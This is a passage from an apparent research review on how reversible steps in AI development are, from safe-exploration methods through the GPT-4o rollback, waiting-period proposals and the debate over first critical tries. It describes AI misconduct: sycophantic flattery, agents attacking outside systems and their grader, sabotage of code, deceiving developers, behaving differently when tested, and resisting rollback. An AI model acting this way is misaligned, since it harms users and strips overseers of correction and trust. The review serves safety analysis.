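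The agent still has to make some mistakes because, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, it can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Their experiments were simulations, where a manual reset could always free the agent from a trap. The learned estimates can also be wrong where the agent has little experience. With a single estimate, the agent failed to learn the puck task and still needed many manual resets. Combining several estimates improved learning and reduced the number of resets.

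### Estimating reversibility from experience

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret et al., 2021) presents a way to estimate whether an agent can undo an action. A classifier is trained on pairs of moments from the agent's experience to predict which came first. If it is confident about the order, the change between the two moments was probably irreversible. Similarly, a viewer can tell when a film of a breaking glass is played backwards, but not when a film of a swinging pendulum is. Nobody has to label the examples, because the agent's recorded experience already contains the correct order.

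One version of the method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for steps that seem hard to reverse. With this penalty, an agent learned to solve all 1,000 levels in a test set for Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a badly placed box can make a level impossible to finish. The other version vetoes such steps and makes the agent choose again. In a simulated garden, an agent with the veto learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass, although it learned more slowly. But the classifier that identifies these steps was trained on recordings of an agent that moved at random and presumably trampled the grass often. For real hazards, someone would have to accept such damage or collect the recordings in a simulation.

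The classifier can also misjudge a reversible step as irreversible because of the agent's habits. If an agent always visits the kitchen before the garden, the move to the garden looks irreversible in the recordings. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this problem by using agents that keep learning and vary their actions. If an agent takes every available action at least 10% of the time, their theory guarantees that an action it could undo in three steps gets a reversibility score of at least 0.05%. This guarantee is very weak, since a step whose before and after states appear in either order equally often scores about 50%. Undoing one push in their Sokoban example takes at least 17 moves, so the guaranteed score there is practically zero. The estimates were still accurate in their Sokoban tests.

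A strict veto can prevent an agent from learning its task at all. In Sokoban, for example, the player sometimes has to push a box onto a target where it can never be moved again. The penalty is more flexible, because the agent can still take an irreversible step if the reward is large enough.

A later method, from *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025), combines a simpler estimate of reversibility with rollback. A program returns the agent to its previous state whenever a step turns out much worse than expected. The paper tests the method in two simple simulations. In one, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and loses 100 points for each fall. In the other, a taxi loses 10 points each time it tries to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place.

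| Version | Average cliff score | Falls per attempt | Average taxi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | −399.8 | 2.21 | −1,652.9 |
| Reversibility estimate only | −427.5 | 2.38 | −1,686.1 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 |
| Both | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 |

Rollback nearly eliminated the falls, but the estimate made the results slightly worse, with or without rollback. An agent at a real cliff couldn't roll back this way, because the simulation provided the undo. Where an undo is available, using it may help more than predicting when it will be needed.

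### Penalising lost options

The methods so far mostly check whether an agent can return to an earlier state. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, instead measures how much the agent's actions reduce access to all possible states. The penalty is

(1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*x*, *s*), 0)

where *N* is the number of states and the sum covers every state *s*. The current state is *x*, and *b* is a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. *R*(*x*, *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1.

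Suppose a room contains two vases, each either intact or broken, giving four possible states. While both vases are intact, the agent can reach all four. Breaking one leaves two states reachable and incurs a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both leaves only one and incurs a penalty of 0.75. If the penalty depended only on whether the agent could restore the original room, it would be the same in both cases, and after breaking the first vase the agent would have no reason to avoid breaking the second.

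If the penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, the agent is also penalized for irreversible changes that people make, which gives it a reason to stop them. For example, it might try to stop a person from eating their lunch, because that can't be undone. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the current state with what would have happened without the agent's action.

A penalty of this kind can block useful permanent changes. An agent that eradicates a disease can no longer reach any state in which people have it, and the formula penalizes the loss of those states like any other. Designers can give such states less weight, but then they have to decide in advance which losses matter, which a general penalty was meant to avoid. The penalty also works only if the agent knows which actions lead to which states, so it can't help the agent choose between the two doors.

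### Asking for help

A person who knows the building could tell the agent which door is safe. Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. If the advisor opens the left door, the agent learns that the left door is safe. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action in every state. The advisor can otherwise be mediocre, so the agent can't expect good results if it always delegates.

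The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. At regular intervals, it picks one at random, weighted by probability, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It takes an action itself only if every hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor might also take it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. It updates the probabilities after each observation and discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

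If the agent plans over *H* steps, its total regret grows no faster than *H*^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly as *H*^(1/4). A horizon 10,000 times as long would require about ten times as many delegations, and the upper limit on regret per step would fall to a tenth of its previous value. These results apply only when the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions are finite.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for much more general environments. It is more likely to ask its mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks.

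Plaut and colleagues address a different limitation of earlier guarantees. An agent can eventually ask about every state if the number of states is finite, but a real agent may never see exactly the same situation twice. Their agent therefore applies what it learned in one state to similar states. Before it acts, it looks for a similar state in which the mentor took the action it plans to take. If it finds one, it takes the action; otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its general predictions of the mentor's choices.

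Over a run of *T* steps, they prove that

regret ≤ *C* × *L* × *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)) × (*d* log *T* + 1/σ)

requests for help ≤ *C* × *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)) × (*d* + 1/σ + *D*)

where each *C* is a constant and *n* is how many numbers describe a state. *L* measures how quickly the mentor's advice becomes unreliable as states become less similar, and *d* measures how complicated the mentor's policy might be. σ is larger when the next state is harder for an adversary to control, and *D* is larger when the states are more spread out.

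Regret and requests for help both grow more slowly than *T*, so in a long enough run the agent does almost as well as the mentor and rarely asks for help. But the improvement is very slow if a state takes many numbers to describe. The next table shows only the effect of the power of *T*.

| Numbers describing a state (*n*) | Requests as a share of 1 million steps | Longer run needed to cut this share to a tenth |
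|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 times as long |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million times as long |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² times as long |

Plaut and colleagues accept that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that an initial set of examples could greatly reduce the number of requests, since the agent would no longer have to learn everything by asking.

Their agent must also be able to tell when a situation is unfamiliar. They give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose sharply above 3 mm, an agent that compared spots only by size could confidently apply the wrong advice. Detecting unfamiliar situations reliably remains a major open problem. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a learned classifier to check whether the agent's current state is irreversible, but such a classifier has the same difficulty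 with states unlike its training data.

The mentor may not recognise the danger either. Cohen and colleagues distinguish between a mentor who acts and one who only vetoes the agent's proposals. A mentor who acts may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, but might see nothing wrong with the same sequence if the agent proposed it. If the mentor can recognise every dangerous proposal, Cohen and colleagues prefer the veto because it interferes less with the agent's work.

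The guarantees of Kosoy, Cohen and colleagues, and Plaut and colleagues all rely on a mentor who demonstrates what to do. An engineer who reviews an AI system's edit to its own training code usually judges a change instead of demonstrating one, and might never have written that change. Even a demonstration is only as safe as the mentor's judgment. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so an agent that follows its mentor into a trap has zero regret.

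### Robots that learn by practice

A coding agent can often start each trial from a fresh copy of its files. Luo and colleagues note that a robot, by contrast, may need a person or a learned reset policy to restore the scene, and that every attempt takes robot time and causes wear. Early grasping robots learned from tens of thousands of real attempts, enough to make even a rare accident likely.

Practice also changes the robot. Grippers wear down and sensors drift out of calibration, so software that worked last month may no longer suit the machine. Knight Capital had a similar problem when it restored old code that no longer matched the incoming orders. A robot's operators may have to recalibrate and retest an old version before relying on it.

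Simulation avoids much of this damage. Luo and colleagues describe Eureka, which rewrites a robot's reward code using results from simulated training. Another system, ENPIRE, lets coding agents change the training infrastructure based on experiments with real robots. In the physical studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed, robots improved their behaviour and sometimes their learning procedures, but none of the studies isolated an improvement that came from recursion.

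But a simulation can include only the dangers that its designers modeled or that appear in its data. A robot that lifts glasses reliably in simulation may still drop and break real ones, and restoring its old controller won't repair them.

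## Which steps in AI development can be taken back?

Like robots, large language models reach the outside world in stages. A laboratory trains a model, lets its own staff use it, and then offers it to the public. At each stage, more of the model's effects lie outside the files that a checkpoint saves.

| Step | Who can reverse it | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | The developer | Hours | Lost computing time |
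| Internal deployment | The developer | Minutes, to cut off access | The code, data and research the model produced |
| Hosted public release | The developer, sometimes on a government's orders | About a day for GPT-4o | Whatever users did with its answers |
| Downloadable weights | Nobody | Never | Every copy, and every model made from one |
| Use in building successors | The developer, if it has records and clean checkpoints | Months | Faults that nobody managed to trace |

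The order of the last two steps, releasing a model's weights and using the model to build a successor, is debatable. Nobody can recall released weights, whereas a laboratory could in principle rebuild a successor without the faulty model's help. But a fault passed to a successor is then in a more capable system, which may help to build the next one.

### Checkpoints and internal use

During training, a program regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights and the other numbers needed to resume. When Google's engineers trained PaLM, a large language model they described in 2022, the model's error suddenly jumped about 20 times. After a jump, the engineers went back to a checkpoint from roughly 100 steps earlier, skipped 200 to 500 batches of data and resumed training, and the jump did not recur. The same batches caused no jump when the engineers used them to train from a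 different checkpoint, so the data alone did not cause the jumps.

Little work was lost because the fault showed up at once in a number people were watching. If a laboratory discovers on day 80 of a run that something went wrong on day 20, it needs a checkpoint from day 20 and has to repeat 60 days of training. A full checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up about 14 terabytes, which gives laboratories a reason to delete old ones.

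A laboratory can end internal use of a model within minutes if the model has no permission to change the access controls, but the work the model has already done remains. Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, so even a few weeks of internal use can leave a lot to check.

Agents can also harm outsiders while a company is still evaluating them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but switching off the agents could not undo the attacks.

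Someone who steals an internal model can post it online for others to download. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

A hosted model runs on computers that the company controls, and users reach it over the internet. The company can therefore replace it without the repairs to users' machines that CrowdStrike's customers had to make.

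In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a Tuesday post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the rollback was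 complete for free users but not yet for paying ones.

None of OpenAI's automated tests before release specifically measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results.

The trial was a canary release that measured the wrong thing. Because the fault was a tendency to please people, a longer trial with the same measurements would probably have strengthened the case for the update. Staff had also tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. One change rewarded answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company has since promised to block releases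 over concerns about behaviour even when the measurements look good.

The rollback could not reverse anything that users had already done on the model's advice, such as resigning from a job.

Retiring GPT-4o altogether was harder. In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, often as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they may not represent ChatGPT users in general. Lai concludes that taking away users' choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about rights.

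In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If ChatGPT still had the 500 million active users that Neowin gave for April 2025, 0.1% would be half a million people. A petition to keep the model attracted more than 20,000 signatures, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. OpenAI still removed the model from ChatGPT this time, but developers could keep using it in their own software.

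*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If that is right, a hosted model may become harder to withdraw the longer people use it, even though the technical procedure stays the same.

A government can also force a company to withdraw access to a model. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models.

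### Downloadable weights

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without the developer's help. In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published the weights of WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on Hugging Face. About a day later, the team took them down and said it had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then, people had downloaded the weights, and they soon posted copies elsewhere. The licence was irrevocable, so they could lawfully keep using, changing and sharing them. If the missed test had later found a problem, Microsoft could not have withdrawn the model.

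A developer can publish a corrected version of a model, but nobody has to install it. People can also remove protections that the developer built in. In 2023, Palisade Research removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

The permanence of published weights is an advantage for many users. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the people who protested its removal could have kept using the model. A developer that is unsure can begin with a hosted release and publish the weights later, but it can't recall weights it has already published. Starting with a hosted release therefore has option value if public use is likely to reveal faults that testing missed.

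### Work that outlasts the model

Withdrawing a model stops it from producing anything new, but its earlier work may already be part of the next model.

Code is the easiest kind of work to check, because people can read it and version control records when each change arrived, but the volume can make checking slow. Suppose a model makes 500 changes a day to a laboratory's code, and someone discovers a serious fault in the model after 30 days. The laboratory would have to re-examine 15,000 changes. Reviewers who can check 200 a day would need 75 days, and in the meantime their colleagues would have to stop building on the suspect code or risk adding to the problem. If the model had sabotaged the code, the harmful changes might look ordinary to a reviewer.

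Generated training data can carry a fault from one model to another more directly. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it trains models on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, although nothing suggests that the withdrawn update passed on its fault this way.

Deleting the examples that visibly show a fault may not be enough. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and then trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned owls. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different weights, so the risk seems greater when updating an existing model than when training a successor from scratch.

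Research findings may be the hardest to withdraw. If a model wrongly reports that a training method does not work, people may abandon the method and plan months of work around that conclusion. Deleting the report does not restore the lost work. Someone has to repeat the experiments, which requires knowing which ones the model ran.

A model can also influence its successors through its users. OpenAI states that feedback about GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. OpenAI intended that influence, but user feedback could also pass on a tendency to flatter users.

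Good records would make a repair easier. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing work. For work done by a model, the log would record which model it was, whether its output feeds into training and which research jobs it launched. The log is meant to let auditors check how much computing a company uses to make its models more capable, but a laboratory could also use it to find what a faulty model had affected. A company's log would not cover other companies. Rivals can distil a hosted model by training their own model on its answers, and they have little reason to announce it.

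### The proposed waiting periods

A laboratory can avoid this tracing if it finds the fault before it uses the model to build anything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a US law that would make companies wait a fixed time before using a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve its successors. The waiting period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could make it much longer.

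Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Amodei calls the arrangement an experiment and has said the period may get longer.

Amodei says the wait is meant to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He thinks AI models may soon be able to build their successors without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that a wait would prevent the process "from accelerating out of control".

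Suppose the first generation of models takes 60 days to build and each new model halves the time needed for the next. Ten generations would take just under 120 days, and any number of further generations would fit into the few hours left before day 120. With a 14-day wait between generations, the first ten would take 246 days, and each further one would add at least 14 more. A fixed wait therefore slows progress most when it would otherwise be fastest. The example assumes that research stops during each wait, but in practice a laboratory would carry on with its older models, so the delay would be shorter.

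### What a waiting period can reveal

Waiting also gives people time to find faults while the model is still easy to withdraw. If faults take *m* days on average to find and the chance of finding one is the same every day, the share still unfound after *w* days is e^(−*w*/*m*).

| Waiting period | Unfound if the average is 30 days | Unfound if the average is 180 days | Unfound if no test can find them |
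|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 63% | 93% | 100% |
| 60 days | 14% | 72% | 100% |
| 90 days | 5% | 61% | 100% |
| 270 days | 0.01% | 22% | 100% |

If faults take an average of 30 days to find, a laboratory that immediately uses a faulty model for research will use it for an average of 30 days before finding the fault. Waiting 14 days before using the model reduces this average to about 19 days, waiting 60 days reduces it to four, and waiting 90 days reduces it to one and a half. In the example with 500 code changes a day, the average number of changes to re-examine falls from 15,000 to about 9,400, 2,000 and 750 respectively.

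If no test can find a fault, perhaps because the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, waiting won't reveal it. Waiting also reveals little about faults that appear only when the model does research, because the rule forbids using it for research. Gans's point about learning by doing applies here. A laboratory could give the model realistic research tasks and discard the results, which would test its behaviour without passing its work to a successor.

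Finding faults also depends on how many people use the model during the wait. OpenAI's staff recognised GPT-4o's sycophancy within three days, when the update had reached ChatGPT's users. A similar fault may go unnoticed for longer in a model that only a few testers can use.

### How much delay to expect

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how far these measures would postpone two milestones. One is AI that fully automates AI research, and the other is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates:

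| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures are very uncertain. The estimates for 60 to 90 days also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland acknowledges is generous.

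Anthropic has separately postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wants the time to improve alignment and better protect the weights from theft. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because other research continues in the meantime. A 14-day wait for every new model would have a larger effect.

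Lifland supports waiting periods but considers even 60 to 90 days too short. His group thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, which probably depends on an agreement with China. Häggström (2026) makes a similar objection in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of models bring Anthropic to the point where it can no longer stop its AI, waiting 14 days for each generation gains only 84 days.

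*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow progress further and delay the point at which the models doing the research can sabotage it or give the next model their own goals. It would also give people nine months to study each model before using it for research. If faults take 180 days on average to find, 61% would still be unfound after 90 days, compared with 22% after nine months.

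A limit on computing could cause a longer delay. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting companies to spending 15% of their computing on making models more capable would postpone an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI abilities) by a year. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, favour combining this limit with a waiting period, because the limit slows research immediately and the waiting period has more effect later.

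The best measure depends partly on what is driving progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the share is below half once the growth in research computing is counted separately. If Tadepalli is right, the case for restricting computing is stronger.

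### Competition and loopholes

A company that waits alone may fall behind its rivals. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as saying that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If rivals did not wait and the company did no useful work during its pauses, a 14-day wait for each of six model generations would use up most of a three-month lead. Waits of 60 days would add up to almost a year. The Straits Times reads Anthropic's choice of a much shorter wait than Amodei wants the law to require as a sign of this pressure. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do.

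A law would bind US companies equally but not Chinese ones. According to Parekh, Amodei says the US lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add that a slowdown would leave Chinese companies with less capable US models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

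Enforcement would be difficult because outsiders can't easily see how a company uses a model internally. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that auditors would have to account for the company's computing, since the company could otherwise do the forbidden research on unmonitored machines.

SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would make large developers wait before using a new model to automate their research, or using its output to materially improve how they design and train frontier models. The bill does not yet specify how long the wait would be. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but warn that it exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ calculations. Training methods are improving so fast that a new model below this limit could probably outperform the older,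 larger models that the rule allows. Developers might also leave the research to startups, which could use the newest models without waiting and pass the results back.

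## Must some step in building advanced AI be right the first time?

A waiting period gives a developer time to find a fault, but it helps only if the developer can still correct the fault. Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), has described a condition under which retraining a faulty system would be enough to fix it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that condition will not hold for advanced AI, so developers will have only one chance to get alignment right.

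### The low-stakes condition

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of an AI system's decisions can matter much before developers can retrain it. Sorting customers' emails is probably low-stakes. If the system misfiles some of them for a week, its developers can collect the mistakes and retrain it. A situation is not low-stakes if AI systems can quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training.

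Let ρ be the largest loss that a single decision can cause, assuming that all later decisions are good. Let *k* be the retraining delay, counted in decisions, so that the model has learned from everything except roughly the last *k* decisions. Let *T* be the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within

O(ρ*k*√*T*)

which means no more than a fixed multiple of ρ*k*√*T*. In the table, that multiple is 1, ρ is 1 and *k* is 100.

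| Number of decisions (*T*) | Limit on total loss | Limit as a share of the worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 10% |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1% |

To see why retraining could achieve this, suppose an aligned system makes all the decisions. The real system then replaces it for the first decision, then for the first two, and so on. Each replacement adds the loss from one decision, which is at most ρ, and after *T* replacements these add up to the total loss. If the developers have a good objective, meaning one that measures each of these losses correctly, they can keep training the model to reduce them. They don't have to foresee every situation, because a model given a new kind of input will do badly for a while and then adapt.

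For convex learning problems, mathematicians have proved that losses under this kind of training grow only in proportion to √*T*. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, and Christiano expects something similar to hold for them but has no proof. Perfect performance is also unattainable in practice, because some decisions take years to show their effects.

The product ρ*k* is roughly the damage a system can do before retraining corrects it. If that is as large as the value of everything at stake, the limit on losses is useless. Suppose everything at stake is worth 10 million units and a single decision could destroy it all. With *k* at 100 and a million decisions, the limit is a trillion units, or 100,000 times the value at stake. Such a decision leads into a trap, like the wrong one of the two doors, and no later training can make up for it.

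Low stakes don't make a system safe either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days. AI could still ruin such a world through thousands of small steps that people do not understand. Retraining would not help, because the score would be wrong. If the score in the example above missed a loss of 0.01 per decision, the missed losses would total only 10,000 over a million decisions. Over 10 billion decisions, they would total 100 million, ten times the formula's limit.

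### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's concern is the case where one failure costs everything. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which he first published in 2022, he argues that alignment must succeed on the "first critical try". He means the first time anyone runs an AI that is capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. The argument combines several claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others:

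1. Above some level of ability, a misaligned AI would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from the failure and try again.
2. Developers can't avoid that level by building only weak systems, because somebody else will build a stronger one. Yudkowsky expects five others to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first.
3. Developers have to do their training and testing while failures are still survivable. Good behaviour must therefore carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones.
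4. Some problems will first appear when the system is already dangerous. An AI can't seriously consider overpowering its developers, for instance, until it has a real chance of succeeding.
5. Abilities may rise quickly, which could make many safeguards fail at about the same time.

If a powerful enough AI would be fatal when misaligned, and someone is going to build one, there will be a critical try, but that alone doesn't make failure likely. Yudkowsky's pessimism rests on the claims about carry-over, late problems and speed, and most of his critics respond to those.

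He does not think alignment is impossible. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed. He also thinks it would be dangerous to have only one try, even with no deadline, or to have a deadline, even with unlimited tries.

### The space-probe analogy

Yudkowsky's (2026) *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence) develops the comparison with space probes. Its first example is the loss of Viking 1, whose engineers could correct most errors by radio, but not an error that cut the radio link. Similarly, a sufficiently capable AI system might resist being rolled back.

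His second example is Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve and built up in the pipes during 11 months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the physics and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no ground test could faithfully reproduce 11 months of slow leakage in space.

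Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to differ from today's AI much more than space differs from a vacuum chamber. He adds that developers understand the inner workings of their models far less well than NASA understood its probe.

The comparison shows how a careful project with tests, experience and a repair channel can still fail permanently. It is less useful for estimating how often that happens, since many probes have succeeded. Yudkowsky acknowledges that NASA could build another probe after losing Mars Observer, whereas he thinks a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody to try again.

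A reader's comment on *Irretrievability* restates the problem as a race between how fast a system goes off course and how fast its operators can correct it. Viking 1's operators lost all ability to correct it, and Mars Observer's operators never saw that anything was going wrong. This framing is close to Christiano's ρ*k*, which is large if each decision can do great damage or if correction is slow. It also makes the dispute easier to handle, because people could try to measure both speeds.

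### Where iterative design fails

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that if this works for AI alignment, people will probably survive, so most of the danger lies in the cases where it doesn't. As an invented example, suppose there is an 80% chance that iteration works, and that the risk of catastrophe is 2% if it works and 50% if it doesn't. The total risk is then 11.6%, and the cases where iteration fails account for 86% of it. Wentworth concludes that safety researchers should concentrate on those cases. The argument doesn't establish how likely they are.

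Iteration can fail if abilities jump so suddenly that the first system to make the jump has to be right, or if an AI behaves well in order to deceive its developers. These two failures were already well known, but Wentworth thinks several less dramatic ones are at least as important.

One is that training hides a problem instead of fixing it. Suppose a software company pays its developers for reducing the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard. The developers will fix some faults, but they will also make the program fail silently. Wentworth thinks training an AI on people's ratings of its answers has the same effect, because it rewards the AI for mistakes the raters overlook. The model described earlier, which learned to make its mistakes more convincing, fits this account well.

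People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The design works perfectly, so tests reveal nothing wrong, and nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. An expert could raise the question, but people who know little about a subject have trouble telling good experts from bad ones.

Feedback can also come too late. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm became clear only after decades of widespread use. A laboratory test would not have revealed it.

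The last failure comes from an earlier essay by Christiano. Trial and error can find the best way to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, because the result is easy to measure. It can't find the best way to help that person decide whether they should, because successful manipulation and real help may look alike. Over time, people could come to depend on institutions that score very well on what is measured but produce poor results, which is another way many small steps could lead to harm.

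Wentworth considers the objection that companies have always hidden their problems and humanity has survived. He replies that wiping out humanity was difficult with twentieth-century technology. This is reasonable, but it makes his argument also depend on how powerful AI becomes before people notice the problems they missed. GPT-4o's sycophancy is an example of a problem that OpenAI missed in testing but noticed soon after release.

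### What earlier failures can teach

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he thinks people can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then. For example, researchers can build small models of alignment failures and work toward standards they can't yet meet for understanding models' internal workings.

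*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) argues that a critical try isn't necessarily likely to fail. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try because you couldn't learn from your mistake if it contained a deadly poison, but nobody worries because it almost certainly doesn't. People have also landed on the Moon and done other very difficult things on the first attempt by practising under conditions similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith thinks the worrying part of Yudkowsky's argument is the claim that AI developers can't practise in this way.

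In a 2026 essay, Yudkowsky questions whether developers can learn enough from earlier systems, though he denies ever having thought they could learn nothing. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, because they can see the difference between the two situations. A clever AI could likewise see that it would gain nothing by misbehaving while its developers could still stop it, so a test's safety always makes it different from the dangerous case in a way that matters.

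After this clarification, the disagreement is mostly one of degree. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Sam Marks described a series of critical tries, with some risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each new level of ability. He thinks work with weaker models can substantially reduce each risk. Suppose there are five levels, each with a 10% risk. The chance of getting through all five is 59%, but it rises to 77% if preparation halves the risk at each level. Marks complains that Yudkowsky hasn't engaged with the best reasons to expect preparation to help. Neither has a measurement that would settle how much preparation helps.

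Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about problems that appear late. Yudkowsky supposes that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after AI systems had begun to deceive their developers, when tests are hardest to trust. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the later problems make little difference, and if they solve it, they can study those problems with systems that no longer deceive them. This is a good reply as long as a solution found in weaker systems still works in stronger ones.

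### If progress is gradual

Christiano also objects that Yudkowsky imagines a sudden leap. He expects AI systems to get better at research gradually, as people do, with no threshold at which they start improving themselves. By the time an AI could overpower humanity with some advanced technology, slightly weaker systems would already exist, and many of them would be helping with alignment research. Developers would also keep training their models as abilities grew, so good behaviour would never have to carry over to a far more capable system all at once. He thinks an AI is unlikely to hide its abilities for long, because training constantly favours systems that do impressive things.

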